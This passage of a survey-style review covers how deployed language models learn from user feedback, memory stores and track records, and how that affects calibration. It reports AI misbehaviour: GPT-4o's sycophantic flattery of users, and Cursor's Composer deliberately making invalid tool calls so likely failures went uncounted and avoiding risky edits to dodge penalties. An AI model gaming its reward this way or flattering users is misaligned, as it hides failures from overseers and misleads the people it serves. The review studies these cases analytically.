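Companies often avoid changing a model's weights because each update requires training equipment and new safety tests, and may damage the model's other abilities. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) therefore kept the weights frozen and gave agents a searchable store of written lessons. All three work for the company that makes the store.

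The agents handled 97 tasks for a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talked to a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. It succeeded if it left the bank's database in the right state. Each agent went through the full set of tasks four times. After each attempt, it reviewed the conversation and wrote a lesson into the store, which started empty.

The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. After a failure it could record what to avoid, but not what to do instead. In the second, a failed agent also received the verified sequence of actions, which it turned into a rule about which actions to take when a customer behaves in a certain way.

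| Model and feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once | Success on the attempt after a success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, full correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, full correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Full corrections helped most, but they were often not enough. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved five of these at least once with verdicts alone and 22 with full corrections. It failed the other 62 on all four attempts, even though it received the right actions after each failure. A stored rule helps only if the agent searches for it, finds it and recognises that it applies.

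The lessons also seem to have helped little beyond the task that produced them. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first-round success was about the same as without memory. But the lessons carried over from one agent to another. Mistral Large succeeded on 28.9% of attempts when it read the store that Sonnet 5 had built, compared with 17.0% when it built its own.

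The feedback in this experiment was always right, and Tablan and colleagues leave the handling of false feedback to other parts of their product. A false correction could be hard to remove, because the agent labels each lesson from a correction a "verified rule" and has instructions never to weaken it. If later experience conflicts with the rule, the agent normally saves a separate note. If the mistaken user's claim were stored as a verified correction, later agents would find a rule to answer "Sydney".

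Tablan and colleagues measured success but not calibration. Their instructions also tell the agent not to soften a rule, because "hedged rules do not survive the next conversation". This risks overconfidence, as the last column of the table shows. If Mistral Large with full corrections had been certain of repeating every success, it would have been 35 percentage points overconfident on the next attempt. With verdicts alone, it would have been 12 points overconfident. Full corrections led the agent to solve more of the hard tasks, which may be why its successes were less stable.

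### Limiting how far a lesson spreads

Changing a model's weights can affect every later answer, so the model may apply a lesson from one conversation where it doesn't fit. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SLIFT that is meant to prevent this. It splits a user's message into separate points and sorts them by how they relate to the original request.

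Let $V$ be the set of fully valid answers to the request, and let $V_c$ be the set of answers in $V$ that also satisfy the user's point $c$.

- If $V_c = V$, every valid answer must satisfy the point. Li and colleagues call this a *Fix*. "It's Canberra" is a Fix for a question about Australia's capital.
- If $V_c$ is smaller than $V$ but not empty, the point is optional. They call this a *Spec*. "Use kilometres" is a Spec, because an answer in miles would also be valid.
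- Everything else is *Null*, such as an unclear complaint or a new request for a poem.

The model that is about to learn does this sorting itself, using only the request and the user's point, with no outside source to check whether a factual correction is true. If it has learned that Australia's capital is Canberra, it can reject the correction "It's Sydney" because no valid answer would satisfy it. But if it has learned with high confidence that the capital is Sydney, it may reject the true correction for the same reason. The filter could therefore discard corrections to the model's most confident errors. Li and colleagues don't report a test with deliberately false corrections.

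SLIFT then trains two small sets of added weights. The first, the *Generalist*, learns the Fixes. At each token of the logged answer, the original model computes one set of probabilities with the Fixes in its prompt, $p_H$, and another without them, $p_B$. Training moves the Generalist's own probabilities, $p_G$, towards both by minimising

$$D(p_G \,\|\, p_H) + 0.5\,D(p_G \,\|\, p_B),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The Generalist thus learns to answer as though it had seen the correction, while the second term limits other changes.

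This objective has no term for the user's reliability. At a single token, it is minimized when $p_G$ is proportional to $p_H^{2/3}\,p_B^{1/3}$. Suppose the original model gives Canberra 20% and Sydney 80% without the correction in its prompt, and 99% and 1% with it. The training target for Canberra is then 93%. If the correction came from a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule would give only 37%. The 93% target is too confident unless something else has established that the user is right.

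The second set of weights, the *Specialist*, handles the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft, then either keeps the draft or specifies a change. Its input doesn't identify the user, so it can't learn that one person likes kilometres, only that some kinds of request usually call for a certain refinement.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

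| Test | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Ministral3-14B, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following explicit instructions | 82.6%, 86.4% | 65.9%, 69.7% |
| Win rate against reference answers | 44.5%, 47.7% | 63.8%, 66.4% |
| Knowledge and reasoning exam | 62.3%, 62.2% | 52.3%, 52.2% |

The training made the models better at following instructions and writing replies that the judging model preferred, but it didn't raise their exam scores. Sorting the feedback was important. A rival method that learned from the user's whole message lowered all three scores for both models. The Specialist also needed examples where the right decision was to leave the draft alone. Without them, the models followed instructions less well than they had before training.

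In a separate experiment with simulated users, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on new requests from 49.2 to 55.9. Six methods that searched past conversations or kept an outside memory all averaged below the untrained model, some slightly and others by a wide margin. An outside store worked well in the bank experiment because the same tasks came up again. Written rules seem better suited to recurring cases, while changing the weights seems better suited to general habits.

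Li and colleagues measured task scores and preferences, but not calibration.

### Keeping one user's choices separate

A personal preference needs a narrower store. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-DLC*, study systems that choose from a fixed list and let the user accept the choice or replace it with another. A frozen language model scores the options, and Jev-DLC adjusts those scores with a record for each user of at most 324 bytes, which contains no text from past conversations.

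Part of the record counts how often the user has chosen each kind of option. If the user has chosen option $a$ in $n_a$ of $N$ past decisions and there are $K$ options, its score changes by

$$2\ln\frac{n_a + 0.5}{N + 0.5K}.$$

Suppose a user is choosing among fifteen tags for films and has chosen "comedy" in three of four decisions. Comedy then gains $2\ln 7$, or about 3.9, over a tag the user has never chosen.

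The record also holds two lists of 32 numbers that represent the direction from rejected options to chosen ones. When the user's choice doesn't score far enough above the alternative, Jev-DLC adjusts these numbers just enough to correct the ranking, up to a limit. The adjustment also affects later options that the language model represents in a similar way.

On 711 film-tagging decisions by 92 users, Jev-DLC raised average accuracy from the frozen scorer's 39.4% to 44.8%. On decisions that came after at least two earlier ones, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 56.1%. Much of the gain may come from simple counting, because a method that only counted past choices, giving recent ones more weight, reached 43.9% on all decisions. The 95% interval for Jev-DLC's advantage over that method ran from −1.3 to 3.4 points. When the options were news stories that kept changing, Jev-DLC raised accuracy only from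 28.0% to 29.7%.

Each record belongs to one user, so a correction can't affect anybody else, whether it is right or wrong. This design therefore suits preferences, such as the one for kilometres, but not facts, such as the capital of Australia. It is less clear how well the method copes with errors in a user's own feedback. It did slightly worse than the frozen scorer in a synthetic test with 20% false labels, but also in a test without false labels.

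Feng and colleagues list ECE and a Brier score among their secondary measures but report no values for either. Those values matter because the formula gives the count term a weight of 2, which could make the probabilities too extreme even if it improves accuracy by letting a user's habits override the scorer more often. In the film example, the count term alone multiplies the odds of comedy, relative to an unused tag, by 49. With a weight of 1, it would multiply them by 7. Jev-DLC softens this effect by blending in a second set of scores that doesn't use the counts, but only a calibration test could show by how much.

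### What users can and can't correct

Feedback from real users is much less helpful than the feedback in most experiments. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether users' first messages after an answer were relevant, identified a problem, and were specific enough to act on. In conversations with simulated users, 97.0% of these messages met all the criteria, compared with 50.4% in conversations with real users. More than a quarter of the real users' messages had nothing to do with the answer.

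People also ask chatbots about things they don't know. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia won't object to "Sydney", and people who do know it have little reason to ask. Users can easily see that a program crashes or that a reply is too long, but they are much less likely to spot an invented reference, an outdated tax rule or a security flaw in working code.

A system that learns from complaints will therefore mostly correct the errors that people can see. Suppose a model makes 100 visible errors, of which users report 60%, and 100 hidden ones, of which they report 2%. If training on the reports removes 90% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, complaints fall from 62 to 8, but errors fall only from 200 to 110. A developer who assumed that users still reported 31% of all errors, as they did before training, would estimate that only 26 remained.

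Users don't report every error, so error counts based on their reports are too low. Learning from the reports makes the undercount worse, because the errors that remain are the ones users rarely notice. A model that based its confidence on complaints would become more confident than its improvement justified.

### When approval becomes the reward

Many products learn from ratings as well as corrections. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer was true. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it after the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

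The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish tests separating the effect of each change.

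Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

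In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may reduce flattery, but a person can remain satisfied for years with a false answer that never causes them trouble. In its longer account, OpenAI also said it would treat hallucination, deception and other behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

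Neither statement reports how the update affected calibration. A simple model shows how rewards based on approval could damage it. Suppose users check a share $v$ of answers and approve of the right ones. They don't check the rest, and approve of those with a probability equal to the model's stated confidence $c$. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the chance of approval is

$$vp + (1-v)c.$$

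The chance of approval always rises with the stated confidence $c$ unless users check every answer. If they check half the answers and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it gets approval 60% of the time by honestly stating 60% and 80% of the time by claiming 100%. Real users may react differently to stated confidence, but the reward is proper only if their reactions happen to follow a proper scoring rule.

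Training for approval can also distort behaviour in less predictable ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions. The researchers randomly assigned users to the original model or one of two trained versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Both trained versions received more love reactions, but the version trained to give those reactions more weight began ending conversations unnecessarily.

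### Products that keep training on their users

By 2026, some companies were updating model weights from user behaviour several times a day. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its programming model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which Cursor collects users' reactions, turns them into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

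In a comparison run on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The report gives no measure of calibration. An edit that stays in the code counts as a success on the first measure even if it contains a fault nobody has found.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad outcomes. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the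 reward.

The model's reward taught it to hide likely failures or to avoid the attempt. To do this, it needed some information about which tasks it would probably fail. A reward for accurate confidence could have taught it to report that risk instead.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect, because people trying to get work done notice when the model stops helping. The argument works well for broken requests and missing edits, which users notice quickly, but less well for hidden faults in code that users keep.

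Cursor's older Tab model, which suggests code as a person types, comes closer to using confidence directly. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough in it. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, the model is trained to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above a set threshold. Cursor reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer that they didn't want.

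These figures show better selection of suggestions, but not whether suggestions with a predicted 40% chance of acceptance were accepted 40% of the time. Even if they were, the confidence would be about whether users accept the code, not whether it is correct.

GitHub found that how often users accept suggestions can be a poor guide to how useful those suggestions are. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company therefore began to optimise its Copilot assistant for how much suggested code users accept and keep, along with other measures.

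Some products learn from both user behaviour and checks of correctness. At its launch in August 2025, GPT-5 used a router to send each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* says that the company continuously trains this router on how often users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness, which is the only one of these signals that directly tests whether an answer is right.

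### Why better answers can leave confidence wrong

A lasting lesson can change how often a model is right, so confidence fitted before the lesson may no longer match its accuracy. In the bank experiment, Sonnet 5 with full corrections solved 26 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Confidence set to the first-round success rate of 27% would have been 23 points too low by the fourth round.

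The right adjustment also depends on which questions come next. Suppose a model answers ten questions about tax law with 90% confidence and gets six right. Users correct the other four, and the system stores the right answers. Because of the four errors, it also lowers the model's confidence on tax law to 60%.

If the system is asked the same ten questions again and uses its stored answers, it gets all ten right, so 60% confidence is now 40 points too low. On ten new tax law questions that the stored answers don't cover, the model may still get only six right, in which case 60% is accurate. Raising its confidence back to 90% because it now answers the old questions correctly would make it 30 points overconfident on the new ones. The system therefore needs to adjust its confidence separately for questions that a stored lesson covers and questions that only resemble them.

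Such measurements take more work when a model is updated often. If a model is right 90% of the time at a given confidence level, checking 400 random answers at that level estimates its accuracy with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Repeating this for a new version every five hours would mean checking about 1,900 answers a day. Automated tests could check many of a programming model's answers, but only for the faults that the tests cover.

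## Showing a model its record of right and wrong answers

A system can put a model's marked answers in the prompt, so that the model has a record of which were right when it states its confidence in the next one. Human forecasters do something similar when they log their predictions and look for systematic errors. Xiao and colleagues point out that language models ordinarily have no such log. Chatbots with a memory keep fragments of old conversations, but these rarely show whether the answers were right.

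A track record can help a model correct general overconfidence and, if it is broken down by subject, identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model states 85% confidence in a hundred answers, fifty about history and fifty about tax law, and gets sixty-nine right. If it learns only the total, it can lower its confidence to 69% on everything, which brings ECE to 0 but leaves AUROC at 0.5. If it also learns that it got forty-five of the history answers right but only twenty-four of the tax answers, it can state 90% for history and 48% for tax. ECE is still 0, but AUROC rises to 0.75 and the Brier score falls from 0.214 to 0.170.

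### Nine paid contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families learn from their failures. In each of 512 trials, a model received nine job offers, one after another. Each job was a short Python task that paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a faulty one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether it worked. All of this stayed in the prompt for later offers.

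The tasks came from two pools, 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. The 512 trials covered every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model could solve half of the tasks it was offered. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even. One that knew in advance which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

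No model became fully calibrated. On the ninth offer, every model's average predicted chance of success was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat, and by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the time. Its profit rose, as did the profits of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. But AUROC improved only slightly for most models, didn't improve for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several smaller models.

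It may seem odd that profit can rise when a model gets no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. If a model accepts a share $a$ of the contracts it can complete and a share $b$ of those it can't, its average profit per offer is

$$\frac{a-b}{2}$$

dollars. Declining half of the offers at random would earn nothing, because $a$ and $b$ would both be 0.5. The model must already have some ability to rank the contracts.

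For example, suppose a model states 95% confidence on fifty contracts and can complete thirty-five of them, and states 80% on fifty others and can complete fifteen. If it accepts whenever its confidence is above 50%, it takes all hundred and breaks even. After some failures, it lowers the two figures to 70% and 45%, so it accepts only the first fifty and earns $20. Its AUROC is 0.70 both before and after, and its average confidence of 57.5% is still higher than the 50% of contracts it can complete.

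Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions matched their stated confidence well. Each model accepted most contracts above a certain confidence level and declined most below it. The models were also risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in confidence could produce a large drop in acceptances.

The experiment had more power to detect a fall in overconfidence than a rise in AUROC, because the tasks came in random order and failing one was weak evidence about which others a model would fail. The prompt also described accepting a contract and then failing as a sign of overconfidence, so some of the change may have come from models following that hint. Staying above 50% after at most eight results isn't necessarily irrational either. A model that started at 80%, and gave that estimate the weight of eight earlier results, would still be at 65% after four successes and four failures,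 though this doesn't justify predictions that hardly moved.

Models that declined a contract received no feedback on whether they could have completed it, so a model that became too cautious would have little evidence of its mistake. Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its chance of success.

### Experience without results

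Working on a task can make a model more confident even when nothing in the prompt shows that the work is going well. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models real software problems, with up to seventy tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose both on problems they went on to solve and on those they failed, though more slowly on the latter.

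*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two chatbots in a drawing game. The players guessed what five practice sketches showed and learned the right answers. They then predicted how many of the next twenty they would get right, made their guesses without feedback, and estimated how many they had got right. The figures are averages, and the error is how far an estimate was from the true score.

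| Player | Right, of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Error, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 2.95, 2.36 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 1.47, 3.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 9.10, 13.47 |

Carnegie Mellon University's public summary, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations after the game. That is true of this game, but the models had done the task without seeing their scores, so the experiment doesn't show that they would ignore a record of their results.

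The practice round is better evidence on that point. Cash and colleagues analysed only the main round, but if Gemini did as badly in practice, it would have recognised about one practice sketch in every four runs. In most runs, it would have recognised none of the five practice sketches, seen the right answers, and still predicted that it would recognise ten out of twenty.

The chatbots' confidence separated right guesses from wrong ones fairly well. AUROC was 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini, against 0.79 for people, although Gemini's figure is based on only about twenty-eight right guesses. ChatGPT's confidence was therefore a useful guide to which guesses were weak, even though it overestimated how many it got right in total.

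Producing an answer may itself raise a model's confidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave science questions in groups of ten to three models from 2024. In one version, the model answered the questions and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it only estimated how many it could get right, and answered in a separate prompt. Averaged over nine sets of questions, asking for the estimate separately lowered ECE from 0.179 to 0.132 for GPT-4o, from 0.247 to 0.145 for Llama 3 70B and from 0.387 to 0.138 for Claude 3 Sonnet. But a single estimate for ten questions can't show which ones the model will get wrong.

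### Replaying a scored game

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, gave models a longer record that included scores for their confidence. The model first plays a game of fifty multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. It picks one of four options, states a confidence $c$ between 25% and 99%, and receives

$$30\log_2(4c)\ \text{ if right,}\qquad 30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\ \text{ if wrong.}$$

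An answer given with 25% confidence, the level of a random guess, scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer gains 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The score is a form of log loss, so a model gets the best average score by reporting its confidence honestly.

The system then includes a record of the whole game in the prompt for every later question. For each round, the record lists the model's answer, its confidence, the right answer and the score, along with running averages and a label such as "overconfident". An instruction to think step by step follows the new question. The table shows averages for four models on an academic exam, trivia and grade-school mathematics.

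| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| With the game | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone produced four fifths of the fall in ECE, largely by making the answers more accurate. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got 13% of the mathematics problems right when it answered immediately and 85% when it wrote out its working, which brought its accuracy much closer to its high confidence. The game lowered ECE by only 0.03 to 0.04, with or without reasoning.

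The record's effect is clearest on trivia, because reasoning hardly affected accuracy there. Averaged over the four models, adding the game to reasoning reduced overconfidence, and ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.12. But confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were wrong, with AUROC falling from 0.74 to 0.70.

The full method's Brier score of 0.166 is also worse than a constant confidence would achieve. If each model had given every answer in a question set the same confidence, equal to its actual accuracy on that set, the average score would have been about 0.153. Nobody knows that accuracy in advance, but a short record of results on the same kind of question would give a good estimate.

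Fang and colleagues' game uses fifty questions with known answers and shows those answers to the model in the prompt, although they say their method needs no labelled calibration set. One could fit a Platt map to the same fifty verdicts, but the researchers don't compare the two methods. The game had an advantage over collecting new verdicts on the target questions, because the same fifty questions served for all three subjects.

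The choice of scoring rule seems to matter little. The researchers also tried a rule that adds $c - 0.25$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call it strictly proper, but it rewards extreme confidence in the same way as the absolute-difference rule described earlier. Yet ECE was on average only 0.011 worse than with the logarithmic rule. The models weren't trained on the score, so it couldn't pull their confidence towards the extremes. Instead, the scores in the prompt showed that they had been overconfident.

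Ten rounds worked about as well as fifty, which also suggests that the models learned something simple from the game. What they learned can be wrong for a new subject. The open model gpt-oss-20B was almost perfectly calibrated on grade-school mathematics, with an ECE of 0.011, and the game alone raised this to 0.049. No experiment gave a model another model's game in place of its own, so it isn't clear whether the record has to be the model's own.

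### Training on past results

A model can learn more than a general tendency from a record of its results on separate questions. In *Enhancing Confidence Expression in Large Language Models Through Learning from Past Experience*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) asked a model each training question many times, rewording it and shuffling the options. They then trained the model to follow a right answer with the share of its attempts that had been right. If every attempt had failed, they trained it to state 0% after a wrong answer, and excluded that answer from the training loss so that the model wouldn't learn it.

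A control run used the same training with random confidences. With Llama 2 Chat 13B, ECE on commonsense questions was 0.147 for the real record and 0.254 for the random one. On mathematics the figures were 0.188 and 0.271. So the model had learned something from its results beyond the format for stating confidence. Its confidence also helped to find errors. It got 57% of all the commonsense questions right. It stated more than 55% confidence on 38% of them, and got 77% of those right.

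Xiao and colleagues built a *generalized correctness model*, a Qwen3-8B that takes a question, another model's answer and that model's name, and gives the probability that the answer is right. They trained it on about 10,000 marked exam answers from each of eight models. For comparison, they also trained eight specialist predictors, each on one model's record.

The general predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866, against 0.825 for the specialists. ECE was almost the same, at 0.024 and 0.026. Here the larger record mostly improved ranking, unlike in the replayed game.

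It also worked on models whose records were not in its training data. On Phi-3-mini, it reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a specialist trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. When a developer releases a new version, they could therefore use other models' results until the new model has a record.

But a predictor that reads the answer can also use its own knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is right. In a version that saw only the chosen option, removing the name of the model that had answered lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Much of what the general predictor learned from its "history" may therefore be how to recognise a right answer rather than how a particular model tends to fail.

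The exam-trained predictor transferred better to new models than to new subjects. On trivia, it ranked answers well but had to be recalibrated using 5% of the trivia data, about 700 marked answers.

### Looking up similar cases

A system can also use a model's track record without training, by looking up past questions similar to the new one. Xiao and colleagues gave the predictor a prompt containing the five most similar past questions, the model's answers, and whether each answer was right. The table shows how well two Qwen3 predictors then judged answers from Gemma 3 27B.

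| Predictor and questions | AUROC, without and with cases | ECE, without and with cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion parameters, exam | 0.725, 0.796 | 0.166, 0.119 |
| 8 billion parameters, exam | 0.738, 0.726 | 0.160, 0.155 |
| 32 billion parameters, trivia | 0.747, 0.785 | 0.154, 0.128 |
| 8 billion parameters, trivia | 0.687, 0.755 | 0.158, 0.145 |

On the exam, the retrieved cases helped the larger predictor but not the smaller one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a predictor needs a minimum level of ability to use them. The trivia results complicate this explanation, because on trivia the smaller predictor's AUROC rose even more than the larger one's.

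Past results on similar questions are more useful than results on unrelated ones for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right, because each new question has its own set of similar cases. If a model has failed four of the five most similar questions, that is a reason to doubt this particular answer. The approach depends on having such cases. Here the old and new questions came from the same benchmark, which makes close matches much easier to find than in a new subject.

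### History or introspection

From these results, Xiao and colleagues conclude that models learn reliable confidence from a history of right and wrong answers rather than by introspection. They argue that a model has little or no information about its own correctness that an outsider lacks, while past results do help to predict whether new answers are right. If so, confidence estimates should come from whichever predictor has learned most from past results, even if a different model wrote the answer.

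The claim about outsiders rests on experiments in which models predict their own and each other's behavior. In one, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B learned to predict, from the question alone, whether each of them would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about its own answers were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama's answers were right 78.2% of the time. But Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done just as well, and these accuracies can't show whether models have self-knowledge.

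AUROC is more informative, and it shows a very small advantage for self-prediction.

| Whose answers | AUROC of Llama's predictions | AUROC of Qwen's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.732 | 0.763 |

Llama was 0.006 worse than Qwen at predicting Llama, and Qwen was 0.031 better than Llama at predicting Qwen. Averaging the two differences cancels out any overall difference in skill between the two predictors and leaves an advantage of about 0.01 for self-prediction. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives 0.009 and 0.005. The researchers give no error margins for these figures, so these small advantages could be due to chance.

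When the predictors could see the answers, their knowledge of the subject mattered far more than whether the answers were their own. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted whether Llama's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama scored 0.788 on its own answers.

Newer models show a similar pattern when they predict their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict results such as how often they would abandon a right answer under pressure. Predictions from a description of the situation correlated at 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model its own measured record raised the correlation to 0.19, but an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. Models predicted no better after reading their own history than after reading another model's.

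Most of those tests concerned behavior, but one measured success rates on different exam subjects. On that test, a model's success rates correlated at 0.83 with the average rates of the other models. Models find largely the same subjects hard, so an outsider can predict one model's errors from where models generally fail.

The main objection to the experiments is also based on this similarity. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the similarity can hide real self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Over all questions, the probes that used another model's activations usually did about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicted one model's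 success usually predicted the other's too.

The researchers therefore looked only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now gave better predictions on factual questions in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but gave no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was larger in the deeper layers, which would make sense if the activations reflected whether the model had retrieved the fact from memory.

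Choosing these questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it has learned to rely on signs that the other model will succeed, they will mislead it whenever the two models differ. But the same disadvantage applied to mathematics, where no gap appeared. And if a model's activations contain signs of its own success, that is a form of self-knowledge. AUROC was also much lower on the selected questions than on the full sets, so the private signal is real but weak.

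*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) supports a similar view for behaviour. A model's explanations of its own choices helped others predict its behaviour better than explanations from different model families did. Access to its own written reasoning could explain part of this advantage, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning.

A model could have some knowledge of its own errors even if outsiders could match every self-prediction. The experiments test whether a model has self-knowledge that outsiders lack, but a person deciding which answers to check only needs the model's predictions to be informative. P(True) is useful for this if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, even if another model could rank them equally well, and it requires no second model.

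Past results predict new ones best when the new questions resemble the old, as the need to recalibrate on trivia shows. The predictor also succeeded with Phi-3-mini, whose record it had never seen, which suggests that some of the benefit credited to history comes from the predictor's own knowledge.

A model's track record can also be useful to another system. GPT-4.1 hardly reacted to its failures, and in Blandfort and Pawar's tests an outside model made better use of the same history. A recalibration map or a separately trained predictor may get more from the record than the model does from reading it in a prompt.

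Introspection has the same limit as probes. An internal signal can, on its own, rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but converting it into probabilities for a new subject requires checked answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated, although nobody had marked their answers. But pretraining compares each prediction with the text that actually follows, billions of times over, and adjusts the model accordingly. If that counts as a history of outcomes, nearly all calibration comes from such a history, and the claim that calibration requires one is true but does little to settle whether a deployed model needs a log of its own mistakes. If only marked answers count, base models are a counterexample, because they are calibrated on familiar kinds of question without them.

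## Remembering recurring errors

An *error-pattern memory* stores kinds of mistake, usually with an explanation and advice, for a system to consult when a similar case comes up. A track record, by contrast, shows which past answers were right. MemPrompt, from *Memory-assisted prompt editing to improve GPT-3 after deployment* (2022), was an early error-pattern memory. GPT-3 gave each answer with a sentence stating how it had understood the question. If it had misunderstood, the user could explain the mistake, and the system added that explanation to the prompt for similar questions later.

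Such a memory helps only if errors recur, the system recognises a recurrence before it answers, the stored diagnosis is right, and the model acts on it. If each of these four conditions held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, the memory would help with 41% of them.

### How often errors recur

In *DeepEdu-F*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) counted how often an agent's failures resembled later ones. DeepEdu-F is software for a Vietnamese AI tutor, but this test used 500 financial problems. The agent got 142 wrong and described each error and its suspected cause. The researchers then compared the descriptions using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into nearby vectors. They treated two failures as related if their similarity was above 0.8 (1 is the maximum).

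By this measure, 115 of the 142 failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five, and 17 resembled at least twenty. Some of these matches may come from shared vocabulary, because all the problems were financial and the same agent described every error. The agent wrote itself lessons throughout the run, but they evidently didn't stop related mistakes.

Failures on the same task recur even more clearly. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent retried 185 tasks it had failed before. It failed about 77% of them again when it had up to two tries at each and no lesson from the earlier failure.

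### From a mistake to a lesson

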